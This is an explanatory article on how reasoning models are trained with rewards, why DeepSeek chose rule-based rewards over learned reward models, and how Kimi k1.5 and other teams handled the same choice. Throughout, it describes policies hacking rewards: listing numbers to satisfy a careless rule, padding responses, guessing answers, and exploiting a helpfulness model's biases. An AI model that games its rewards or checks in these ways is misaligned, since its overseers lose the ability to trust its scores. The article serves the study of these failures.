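# Reward hacking as the reason for rule-based rewards in training reasoning models

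## What rewards can train a reasoning model, and how can a model hack them?

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task the designers meant to reward. It arises in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its outputs more than others. It matters for reasoning models, the large language models that write out long working before they answer, because much of their skill comes from this kind of training. Their rewards can come from a fixed program that, for instance, checks whether the final number is right, or from a second neural network that rates each response. The Chinese company DeepSeek, the best-known team to choose a program, cited reward hacking in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) as a reason not to score reasoning tasks with neural networks.

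### The training loop

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. In each round of training, the policy receives a batch of questions and samples several complete responses, called rollouts, to each one. Sampling is random, so some rollouts reach the right answer while others go wrong early or ramble. Each rollout then gets a reward, which is a single number. An update adjusts the policy's weights to make rollouts with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely, and the updated policy samples again. This loop includes no worked solutions, so the designers can specify what they want only through the reward.

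"Better-rewarded" needs a baseline. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an extra network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others for the same question. Rollout i has the reward rᵢ, and its advantage, the signed weight that the update gives it, is

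Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Suppose the policy samples 16 rollouts, 2 of them correct, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 2/16 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. The two upward pushes together weigh as much as the fourteen downward ones.

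*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives a closed form of the formula for rewards of 0 and 1. If p is the share of correct rollouts, a correct one gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). The update therefore reinforces a success more strongly the rarer it is. A single success in 16 rollouts gets +3.87, while each of fourteen successes in 16 gets only +0.38. This is sensible when the rare success is a real solution to a hard problem, but a rare trick is reinforced just as strongly. Some variants, such as the one in *GRPO-VPS* (2026), subtract the mean but skip the division. With one correct rollout in eight, this gives +0.875 for the correct rollout and −0.125 for each wrong one, which are smaller than the values with division but have the same seven-to-one ratio.

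In GRPO, when all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Also, when the reward depends only on the result, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out. If a rollout makes a mistake in its second line but still reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the mistake too.

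### Four rewards applied to one problem

Take a short problem. Pens cost £3 each; Maya buys 4 and pays with a £20 note; how much change does she get? The reference answer, meaning the known correct answer against which a response can be compared, is 8. Suppose the policy samples three responses:

- Response A computes 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 8, and answers 8.
- Response B computes 20 − 4 = 16, then halves 16, and answers 8.
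- Response C computes 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 9, and answers 9.

The table gives the rewards that four kinds of scorer might hand out. The scores in its last three rows are invented for illustration.

| Reward | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Process reward model (step 1, step 2) | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.99, 0.04 |
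| Generative reward model | "Both steps hold." 10/10 | "Subtracts pens from pounds; the answer is luck." 2/10 | "Right method, slip in the subtraction." 4/10 |

A **rule-based reward** comes from a fixed program that contains no trained model. Here the program extracts the final number and compares it with 8. For a coding task, it would run the submitted code on unit tests. The program takes little compute, and anyone can read its rule, but it gives A and B the same reward because it checks only the final number.

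Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often a model reaches the right answer through wrong steps. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter model in two ways, once on its own samples that reached the right answer and once on the samples that a learned reward model scored highest. Human annotators then checked the working in its solutions to grade-school problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found at least one wrong step in 12.4% after the first kind of training and 5.5% after the second. The raters disagreed a lot, though. The first figure is 2.1% if both raters had to object and 22.8% if one objection was enough, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

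An **outcome reward model** is a neural network that scores a whole response or its final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "outcome reward" for any 0-or-1 verdict on the final answer, which a plain program can compute, but an outcome reward *model* is always learned. Uesato and colleagues trained a language model to predict, after each step, whether the finished solution would match the reference answer. To their surprise, its predictions agreed more closely with human labels on the individual steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. That is why the table gives B a lower score than A, although both end in 8. They warned that the effect may be specific to their dataset.

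A **process reward model**, or PRM, is a neural network that scores each step of the reasoning. Its training labels are expensive. Annotators for Uesato and colleagues marked the first major mistake in each solution; every step before it counted as correct and everything from there on as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions. The labels make the feedback much finer. B fails at its first line, whereas C has a sound first step and a bad second one, and the update can treat those steps differently. The drawback is that the reward again comes from a trained network. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a PRM brings back the openness to gaming that programmed checks had removed from the scoring of final answers.

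A **generative reward model** is a language model that writes a judgement before giving a score or a preference. Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars* that such models commonly follow the "LLM-as-a-judge" pattern, in which a general-purpose language model grades according to instructions. The instructions may include a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. For Maya's change, a rubric might ask for the amount in pounds and for each subtraction to make sense. Unlike a bare score of 0.60, the written critique lets a person see why B scored 2.

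These categories overlap. A generative reward model can serve as an outcome model by grading a whole response, or as a PRM by grading it line by line.

### Judging with a reference answer and without one

When a learned model scores a response, its inputs matter at least as much as its architecture. Suppose a fourth response solves Maya's problem correctly and ends with "eight pounds". A program that compares character strings gives it 0 because it can't find "8". A learned answer checker can correct this error because it receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and only has to decide whether "eight pounds" and "8" mean the same thing. Without the reference answer, a learned model has to calculate Maya's change itself or judge the response by how convincing the working looks.

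Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, write a reward computed without a reference answer as R(q, r) and one computed with it as R(q, gt, r), where q is the question, r the response and gt the reference answer. To measure the difference, they had twelve language models judge 2,000 responses with and without the reference answer in the prompt. Human annotators had labeled half of the responses correct, so guessing scores about 50%. Without the reference answer, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and from 83.3% to 75.0% for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Eleven of the twelve models lost between 5.6 and 19 percentage points, and the other, a one-billion-parameter model, did worse than guessing either way. Dedicated reward models that never receive a reference answer picked the correct response out of a pair 62% to 78% of the time.

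That is a large gap, but these accuracies were measured on a fixed set of responses, none of which came from a policy being trained against the judge in question. They show how often a judge errs on ordinary text, whereas training pushes a policy towards the text that the judge gets wrong. A checker that is right 96% of the time could still have one error that a policy could easily find and exploit on every question.

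A generative reward model can be given the reference answer when it judges a response, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains policies against models of this kind. A reward model can also learn from reference answers and then score new responses without them. The outcome reward model of Uesato and colleagues and the reward model in *DeepSeekMath* both work this way, with training labels that came from comparing responses with known answers.

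Essays and advice on difficult emails have no reference answer, so a learned model has to score their quality directly, perhaps with a rubric.

### Reward hacking, overoptimisation and KL divergence

Suppose a careless programmer wrote the rule for Maya's problem so that it gives reward 1 whenever the number 8 appears anywhere in the response. A policy could hack this reward by listing every whole number from 0 to 20, and the same list would work for every question graded this way whose answer is a whole number in that range. The policy can learn this without any intent to cheat, because the update depends on the reward and not on how the rollout got it. If one rollout in 16 happens to contain such a list and the other fifteen fail, its advantage is +3.87, and the update makes lists more likely in the next round.

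Learned rewards have flaws that are harder to see in advance. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists forms of reward hacking that researchers have reported, including meaningless repetition, very short steps and text that resembles reasoning but never solves the problem. It also counts correct answers reached through incorrect logic. By that standard, Response B is a minor case of reward hacking if the designers wanted sound reasoning, but just a lucky guess if they only cared about the number.

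Overoptimisation means training a policy against a reward past the point where true quality stops improving. For example, an outcome reward model might mildly prefer long working because the careful solutions in its training data tended to be long. Early in training the policy skips steps, so longer responses are better, and the score and accuracy rise together. Once the policy writes out all the useful steps, only padding can add length. The score keeps rising, but accuracy levels off and then falls as the responses wander. This pattern is regular enough that researchers have fitted a mathematical law to it. Because the reward rises throughout, overoptimisation can only be detected by measuring true quality separately.

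Pan and colleagues use "reward hacking" and "overoptimization" as synonyms, but the distinction is useful because reward hacking is an exploit and overoptimization is a period of training. For example, the carelessly written rule above can reward lists from the first round, without the policy ever having improved.

A learned reward model is especially vulnerable to hacking because it learned from a finite set of responses, and its scores are most reliable for similar responses. As training changes the policy, the rollouts become less like that set, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Pan and colleagues add that even small changes in wording can shift a score substantially. A rule-based program avoids the problem of drift because it isn't trained on data. Its bugs may be just as exploitable, but a person can at least find them by reading the code.

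The usual way to measure the drift is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares the policy's output distribution with that of a fixed reference model, often the policy as it stood before training. Despite the name, the reference model has nothing to do with the reference answer. In the notation that Mroueh uses, with π for the policy, π_ref for the reference model and o for a response to question q,

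KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log( π(o|q) / π_ref(o|q) )

where the average runs over questions and over responses sampled from the policy. Suppose the reference model answers Maya's problem in one line half the time and step by step the other half. If the policy does the same, the divergence is 0. If it works step by step 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, and at 99% it is about 0.64.

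*DeepSeekMath* defines GRPO with a training objective that subtracts a multiple of this quantity, and uses a coefficient of 0.04 in its own training run. Moving away from the reference model then improves the objective only if the extra reward exceeds the added penalty, which tends to keep the policy among responses that the reward model can score sensibly. But the penalty depends only on distance, so a shift towards careful working is penalised as much as an equally large shift towards padding, and an exploit close to the reference model's ordinary behaviour is hardly penalised at all. Pan and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that a KL penalty alone does not fully prevent reward hacking.

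## What did DeepSeek say about learned reward models, and what evidence did it publish?

DeepSeek trained its 2024 mathematics and coding models against learned reward models and reported good results. In January 2025 it released two new models whose reasoning tasks did not use learned reward models: R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning straight from a base model, and R1, which added several rounds of fine-tuning. DeepSeek gave reward hacking as a reason. It later published one curve in support, which shows a policy getting worse at programming while its reward score rose. That score came from a different kind of learned reward model, one that rates helpfulness.

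### Learned rewards in the models of 2024

DeepSeek trained the reward model in *DeepSeekMath* on labels from a rule that checked final answers, and it could have used that rule as the reward. It saw an advantage in the learned score because the score varies by degree, so the update can reinforce or penalise rollouts by different amounts, whereas a check of the final answer gives all correct rollouts the same reward.

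The team also tried a process reward model. All the step scores in a group go into one pool, and each score r becomes r̃ by subtracting the pool's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Token t in rollout i then gets the advantage

Aᵢ,ₜ = sum of r̃ over the steps of rollout i that end at or after t

so each step also carries the scores of the steps that follow it. Take the invented step scores for Maya's change. Their mean is 0.525 and their standard deviation is about 0.462. Response A, which is sound throughout, gets +1.99 on its first step and +0.98 on its second. Response B gets −1.95 and −1.03. Response C, which slips only in the subtraction, gets −0.04 and −1.05, so the update leaves its sound first step almost untouched and discourages the slip.

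In trials with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO with an outcome reward model beat a rule-based method that sampled responses and fine-tuned the policy on the correct ones. GRPO with a process reward model did better still. But the rule-based method reinforced every correct response equally and ignored the wrong ones, while GRPO also made wrong ones less likely. The comparison didn't include GRPO with a rule-based reward, which DeepSeek later chose for R1-Zero, so the gain over the rule-based method might come entirely from the algorithm rather than the learned rewards.

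The main run trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on about 144,000 questions, with 64 rollouts per question and at most 1,024 tokens per rollout. The policy reached 88.2% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school problems, and 51.7% on MATH, which contains competition problems. It also beat the model it started from on every benchmark evaluated, including those outside its training material.

DeepSeek already suspected that a fixed reward model might not keep up with a changing policy. In a further experiment, it therefore retrained the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, mixed in 10% of older data, and reset the KL reference to the current policy. Two rounds of this improved the results, with most of the gain in the first.

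The team also had doubts about its rewards. It wrote that nobody can guarantee a reliable reward signal on very complex tasks, and cited a report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of step judgements, were wrong. It also found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but not the chance that at least one of them was right. The training seemed to make good answers more frequent without adding new ability. Among other remedies, the team proposed a reward model that generalises better to unfamiliar questions, since otherwise reinforcement learning might only stabilise what the policy could already produce.

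A few months later, in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), DeepSeek gave a different reason for using learned rewards. It had about 40,000 prompts in mathematics and code, and every code prompt came with test cases that could have supplied a rule-based reward. But some problems had only a few tests, which a wrong program can pass, and this makes the reward noisy. DeepSeek therefore trained a reward model on the test results and used its scores instead of the results themselves. On two in-house sets of problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, the reward model "clearly outperforms" the raw test results, and DeepSeek used it in all later experiments in the paper.

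A reward model trained on flawed test verdicts can improve on them, plausibly because the flaws are scattered across test suites. A common bug fails most suites, so the model can learn to score it low even where a weak suite misses it. DeepSeek claimed that the reward model was more robust and generalised better, but did not analyse why.

Later work supports this result only for some reward models. *CodeScaler* (2026) compares three of them with the pass-or-fail signal from tests on 24,000 programming problems. The team's own model beat the tests, but SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model, and AceCodeRM, which is specific to code, did not. The team credits its preference data, which it took from verified problems, and a method of extracting code and shaping the reward that kept training stable. The comparison calls for some caution because the team tested its own model against rivals,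 but the failure of a reward model built for code is still informative. DeepSeek's 2024 success involved one reward model and one training run, and it doesn't carry over to learned code rewards in general.

By December 2024, before R1, DeepSeek was already combining rule-based and learned rewards. For DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that shares its base with R1, it used rules wherever they could check the answer, reasoning that rules resist manipulation. It used a learned reward model for the rest, and trained that model on judgements with the reasoning written out before the score, partly to make the model harder to hack.

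### The reason in its two versions

In the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek wrote that it used neither outcome nor process reward models for R1-Zero because it had found that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning. In the revised version, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek based the decision on its "observation that neural reward models are susceptible" to reward hacking.

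The September wording is only a little firmer. "May suffer" could express a general worry, while "our observation" suggests that the team saw reward hacking happen. But the January sentence already had "we find", and calling a model susceptible still describes a tendency. Neither sentence names a reward model, a task or a training run. The main change in September was that DeepSeek added a figure.

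Both versions add that retraining a reward model takes additional resources and complicates the training pipeline. These two reasons follow from the first, because a team has to retrain the reward model only if the policy learns to exploit it or drifts away from what the reward model can score. Retraining had worked as the remedy in *DeepSeekMath*, but by the time of R1 the company treated the need for it as a drawback.

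According to the supplement to the *Nature* article *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a learned reward model has to occupy GPU memory and process every rollout. Rule-based checks need no GPU memory, and although they can be slow, DeepSeek's system runs them while the GPUs are busy with other work. R1-Zero avoided the overhead of learned reward models entirely, but R1 avoided only part of it because its last training stage used them.

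Learned reward models also have practical drawbacks, so it is hard to know how much reward hacking influenced DeepSeek's decision to use rule-based rewards. Even a team that expected no hacking might prefer a program that takes little compute to a second large network, if the program scored mathematics well enough.

A learned reward model could work under DeepSeek's training conditions of 2024 and fail under those of 2025, so the good results of 2024 do not refute reward hacking as the reason for rule-based rewards. *DeepSeekMath* capped rollouts at 1,024 tokens and used a KL coefficient of 0.04. For a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by the R1-Zero method, the *Nature* supplement gives a cap of 32,768 tokens, a coefficient of 0.001 and a new reference model every 400 steps. The two papers write the penalty slightly differently, so the fortyfold difference in coefficients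 is only a rough comparison. Longer responses and a weaker constraint to stay near the starting model give a policy more room to find text that a reward model overrates. A direct test would train a policy on mathematics at R1's scale with the learned reward of *DeepSeekMath*, but DeepSeek has not published one.

### Objections to process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* discusses process reward models separately, in a list of unsuccessful attempts. It raises three objections to them, only one of which concerns reward hacking.

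Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Each line of a grade-school solution is a natural step, but R1-Zero's responses run to thousands of tokens, with false starts, checks and changes of plan, and there is no obvious way to divide them into steps.

It is also hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek found that labels from a model might not be good enough, while human labels don't scale. Long reasoning makes this harder, for a reason DeepSeek gives elsewhere when explaining why it avoids PPO's value network. As responses grow longer, the policy more often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial response becomes a poor guide to the final result. Step scores have the same problem. If a rollout makes a mistake in its third paragraph and corrects it in its tenth, a process reward model's penalty on the third paragraph is correct for that step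 but misleading about the whole response. The penalty may even discourage the trial and correction that DeepSeek wanted the policy to learn.

DeepSeek's remaining objection is that a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it brings the drawbacks already mentioned. "Inevitably" is much stronger than the "may" that DeepSeek applied to neural reward models in general in the same January text. To support the claim, DeepSeek cites a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues on overoptimisation of reward models that score whole responses. The study gives good reason to expect trouble from a learned reward under heavy training, but it doesn't establish that trouble is inevitable, and Gao and colleagues didn't test step-by-step rewards.

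DeepSeek found process reward models useful for reranking several finished responses and for guiding a search, but judged that during large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the extra computation "in our experiments". It evidently ran such experiments but published no scores from them, no size for the reward model and no example of a hacked step. It also warned that its failures do not show that the method can't work. *DeepSeekMath* is a reason to take that warning seriously, because step scores beat outcome scores there on short solutions. Other teams have since run experiments on how such hacks arise.

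### The rewards for R1-Zero and R1

R1-Zero's reward is the sum of two rule-based parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

For mathematics, the policy has to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer. The accuracy reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases determine whether the answer is correct. The format reward encourages the policy to enclose its reasoning in a pair of tags, separate from the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* calls these the "accuracy reward model" and the "format reward model". The names can mislead, since neither contains a trained network.

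If the format reward is worth 1, the same as the accuracy reward, a wrong answer with the right tags earns as much as a right answer without them. This matters early in training, but stops mattering once every rollout in a group uses the tags. The format reward then adds 1 to each rollout's reward and to the group's mean, which GRPO subtracts, so the advantages depend only on accuracy.

The rule-based reward also limited what the policy could practise on, because it avoids the need for a learned judge partly by excluding tasks that require one. The *Nature* supplement describes reasoning data that include 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, all with answers that a program can match. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

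*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* had objected that thin test suites make a noisy reward. That problem remained, and this time DeepSeek responded by writing better tests. For the data that prepared R1 for reinforcement learning, it gathered 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from a similar site, AtCoder. The original tests were not public, so it had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate candidate tests. It threw out tests that known correct submissions failed, then kept those that exposed flaws in known incorrect ones. A trained model helped build this check, but the finished check is a fixed program, so the policy can't raise its score by writing more persuasively.

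DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1 on a few thousand worked examples, then trained it through reinforcement learning with the same kind of rules. The policy had begun to mix languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. It summed this reward with the accuracy reward. After another round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek ran a second stage of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps, meant to make the model helpful and harmless as well as good at reasoning.

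Here DeepSeek used learned rewards for general requests, such as creative writing or role-play, and kept rule-based rewards for reasoning questions. A helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses scored answers to the general requests. A safety model trained on data from 106,000 prompts checked for harmful content.

DeepSeek had the helpfulness model score only the final summary that the user would read, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scores the whole response, including the reasoning. A language model supplied the preferences used to train the helpfulness model. DeepSeek prompted that language model to write its own answer first, compare both responses with that answer, and then choose one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one response to a clear win for the other. A policy trained on the resulting scores therefore learns from a model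 trained on another model's judgments rather than on people's. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens but did not apply that limit when scoring rollouts.

DeepSeek included the general data and the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, because more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking". It therefore excluded learned rewards from reasoning tasks but used them briefly on tasks for which it had no rule, which is a less absolute practice than its explanation for R1-Zero might suggest.

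### The Codeforces curve

The evidence for stopping is a single figure in the *Nature* supplement, which plots one training run over about 700 steps. The reward from the helpfulness model trends upwards on an axis from 3.00 to 5.00, while pass@1 on Codeforces (the average share of attempts that solve the problem) declines on an axis from 0.28 to 0.36. The decline therefore can't be much larger than eight percentage points.

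DeepSeek presents the figure as an example of reward hacking, and explains that a policy that exploits a reward model's biases may get worse at complex reasoning. The figure is useful evidence that a learned reward can be a bad guide to a policy's overall quality, because anyone who watched only the reward would have thought the run was going well.

The figure is weaker evidence for the decision about R1-Zero, which concerned learned rewards for reasoning, such as an outcome model that predicts whether a mathematical answer is right or a process model that scores the steps. The figure shows neither kind of model. A model that has learned to judge which of two essays reads better hasn't been trained to judge whether a program works, so its failure on programming tasks is little evidence of how a reward model trained on correct and incorrect programs would do.

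The figure also may not show reward hacking at all. Hacking would require actual helpfulness to stall or fall while the helpfulness score rises, and DeepSeek plots no independent measure of helpfulness, such as ratings by people or by a different judge. The responses may have been getting more helpful while the policy lost some programming skill because training for one kind of task interfered with another. Fine-tuning a network changes weights that many skills share, so such a loss could occur even if the reward had no flaw.

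GRPO could cause such interference. The helpfulness model scores only the summary, but every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so the update also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. Short, loose reasoning that happens to precede a high-scoring summary becomes more likely, which could hurt performance on contest problems. This is conjecture, because DeepSeek published no responses from the run.

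Another experiment in the same supplement gives reason to take interference seriously. DeepSeek trained a seven-billion-parameter model with and without its language-consistency reward. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, language consistency stayed stable and mathematics scores were about the same, but scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, were slightly worse. DeepSeek described that loss as a trade-off for readable output. The reward is a word count that uses no trained model, and the policy earned it by doing what DeepSeek wanted, so the loss was not reward hacking. A helpfulness reward could lower performance in the same way.

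Unlike the language experiment, the Codeforces figure has no control run. DeepSeek also doesn't say which model it trained for the figure, what mix of prompts it used, or whether it kept rule-based rewards for code alongside the helpfulness score. If the run contained no programming problems, some loss of programming skill would be unsurprising under any reward. If the helpfulness model scored the programming answers themselves, the figure would be much stronger evidence for DeepSeek's claim, because the policy might have learned to write code that looks good but fails its tests.

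A better experiment would compare a policy trained with the helpfulness reward to one trained on the same prompts without it. At regular intervals during training, people would rate general responses from both without knowing which policy wrote them. If the ratings fell while the learned score rose, that would be reward hacking. If the ratings rose and only programming got worse, DeepSeek would have found a trade-off between helpfulness and programming performance.

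The finished R1 doesn't show whether preference rewards harm programming ability either. It had 400 steps of preference rewards and reached a Codeforces rating of 2,029, against 1,444 for R1-Zero, which had none. A short period of preference training is therefore compatible with strong programming. But R1 also went through fine-tuning and more rule-based training on code, and the gains from these could hide any harm from the preference rewards.

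DeepSeek did not publish a training run with a learned reward on reasoning tasks in its account of R1. None of the sixteen figures and twenty-nine tables in the supplement's lists is labelled as showing such a run. The company's published results with learned rewards on mathematics and code date from 2024, and they are favourable.

The claim about reasoning tasks therefore rests on DeepSeek's word. It deserves some credit, because DeepSeek had built learned rewards for mathematics and code, had liked them, and had every opportunity to see them fail at a larger scale. Its reference to process reward models in "our experiments" suggests that it did try them. But without a published curve, nobody outside the company can tell how soon the hacking began, whether a better reward model would have delayed it, or whether the problem was severe or just inconvenient enough to make a simple rule attractive.

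### Language models that compare answers

In the discussion at the end of the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek reports that it found two kinds of reward robust against hacking: rule-based rewards, and a language model that checks answers against a reference answer. Its conclusion therefore does not rule out all use of neural networks in the reward.

Between R1's two stages of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled many responses to reasoning questions and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all, for fine-tuning. For some questions, a program could not easily match the response against a reference answer. DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, the reference answer and the response in these cases, and the model wrote an analysis before classifying the response as correct or incorrect.

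Here the judge only filters a batch of responses, so the policy can't adapt to the judge's mistakes over hundreds of further updates, as it could if the judge supplied the reward in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's claim of robustness may well extend to that harder case, but the use it documents for R1 doesn't test it.

DeepSeek found that comparison with a reference answer works particularly well when the answer is short and well defined, such as a phrase or a single sentence. The method generalises poorly to open-ended generation and long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective and a good essay can differ from the reference essay.

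For creative writing and open-ended questions, DeepSeek had no reward that it was willing to train against for long. It lists reward hacking among the limitations in the revised paper, and warns in the supplement that relying on reinforcement learning alone can lead to hacking and poor behaviour on ill-defined tasks. R1 therefore learned these tasks mainly from fine-tuning on about 200,000 non-reasoning examples, with preference rewards added for the last 400 training steps.

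## Did Kimi k1.5 and other teams give the same reason?

The Kimi team and others mostly did not give reward hacking as their reason for using rule-based rewards. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) came out in the same month as DeepSeek's R1 and describes a similar kind of training. But the Kimi team, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a learned reward model in reinforcement learning to decide whether free-form answers match the reference answer. It did avoid process reward models and a value network like PPO's, which predicts how much reward to expect. The team discussed reward hacking as a concern in choosing questions.

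### Kimi's rewards

The main reward in *Kimi k1.5* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Where possible, fixed rules decide this, such as requiring a program to pass a set of tests. Many problems on the web come without tests, so the team had its own base model write test generators. A test counted as valid if at least 7 of 10 known solutions agreed on the output, and a problem entered the training set if at least 9 of 10 known solutions passed all its valid tests. Of a sample of 1,000 contest problems, 323 entered the training set.

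Responses grew much longer during training, so the team added a reward for brevity. If min and max are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses to the same question, a response of length len has the value

λ = 0.5 − (len − min) / (max − min)

A correct response gets λ, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response gets λ only when λ is negative. Without that condition, the policy could have been rewarded for short wrong answers.

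The Kimi team did without process reward models for the sake of simplicity. Some earlier methods search through partial solutions, using a critic model to score each one and continuing from the most promising. The team observed that both the steps and the critic's comments are text, so a model that can write long enough responses could try a step, criticise it and back up within one response. The team trained with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, saw planning, reflection and correction in the responses, and concluded that strong results don't require tree search, value functions or process reward models. This is a much weaker claim than DeepSeek's claim that process reward models inevitably lead to reward hacking.

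### The argument about wrong steps

Leaving out the value network made training more efficient. The team also offered a hypothesis about why a value network might be harmful, using an example with two possible next reasoning steps, one that leads directly to the correct answer and one that contains an error.

In the earlier example of Maya's change, a policy that has written 4 × 3 = 12 might continue with 20 − 12 = 8, which always leads to the right answer, or with 20 − 12 = 9, an error it later corrects 40% of the time. If it takes each step half the time, its chance of success before choosing is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. A perfect value function would output these chances, so the correct step would get an advantage of 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 and the wrong step 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, even in a rollout that later recovers.

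Kimi's update uses only the final result. It subtracts the mean reward from each rollout's reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the mean is 0.7, a rollout that makes a mistake but reaches the right answer gets 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 on every token, including those in the mistake. The team argued that the policy can learn trial and error this way, and that exploring the wrong step is "extremely valuable" for learning to write long reasoning.

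The argument is weaker than it looks. The slip gets +0.3 in the 40% of cases where the policy recovers and −0.7 in the 60% where it doesn't, for an average of 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.7 = −0.3. Over many rollouts, the final-answer reward therefore discourages the slip exactly as much as the perfect value function would. The value function would also give the correction 1 − 0.4 = +0.6, so it wouldn't discourage recovery.

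The hypothesis is more plausible if the value network predicts badly, as it might on long, winding responses. It is also a stronger objection to process reward models, because penalizing a mistake that is later corrected lowers the rollout's total reward, while a value function only redistributes credit for the same final reward.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on value networks. The team kept one, training policies with PPO, and compared two settings of a parameter that controls how far each token's advantage depends on the value network's later predictions. At 1, those predictions drop out, and the advantage is the final reward minus the reward expected at that point. A slip in a rollout that recovers therefore gets +0.3, as it does under Kimi's method. At 0.95, the influence of the final reward shrinks by 5% per token, so less than 1% of it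 remains 100 tokens back, where the advantage depends almost entirely on the value network's predictions. Training reward rose quickly and held steady with the parameter at 1, but rose slowly and fluctuated at 0.95.

This supports the Kimi team's suspicion of intermediate judgements but not its decision to remove the value network. With the parameter set to 1, Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. DeepSeek's model of the same size, trained by the R1-Zero method without a value network, scored 47.0% and needed ten times as many training steps.

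### Questions that a model can guess

*Kimi k1.5* discusses reward hacking on hard questions whose answers are easy to guess. A policy can reason badly and still earn the full reward by luck, as Response B did on Maya's problem. Replacing a learned reward model with a rule doesn't prevent this, because it would happen even if the answer check never made a mistake.

The team removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions because they are prone to this kind of false positive. It then asked a model to guess the answers to the remaining general questions without any reasoning, and discarded each question the model got right within eight attempts. The team found that eight attempts were enough to remove most of the easily hacked questions.

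Eight attempts make a strict test. If a model has a chance g of guessing correctly each time, and the guesses are independent, the chance that the filter removes the question is

1 − (1 − g)⁸

If a question has four options, a random guess is right with probability g = 0.25, and the filter removes the question with probability 1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90. The probability rises to 99.6% for a true/false question and falls to about 0.8% if the answer is equally likely to be any of 1,000 integers. The filter would therefore have removed most of the categories that the team excluded outright, except for proofs, which have no short answer to guess.

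Models guess some answers more often than others, though. Many mathematical problems have answers such as 0, 1 or 2, and a model that tends to guess small numbers can get one of these right by luck. The filter would discard such a problem even if solving it properly takes a lot of reasoning. It would also discard any problem that the model can properly solve without writing out its reasoning. The team accepted these losses to get questions on which a correct answer is better evidence of correct reasoning.

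DeepSeek kept multiple-choice questions for R1, while Hu and colleagues excluded them because their rule had trouble evaluating them. The French company Mistral, in *Magistral* (2025), rewrote them as open problems to make checking more robust and the problems harder. All four teams left out proofs. Only the Kimi team gave reward hacking as its reason for excluding questions; the others cited the difficulty of checking them.

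### Two reward models for mathematics

The same answer can be written in different forms, such as a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2), so the Kimi team tried two designs for a learned answer checker.

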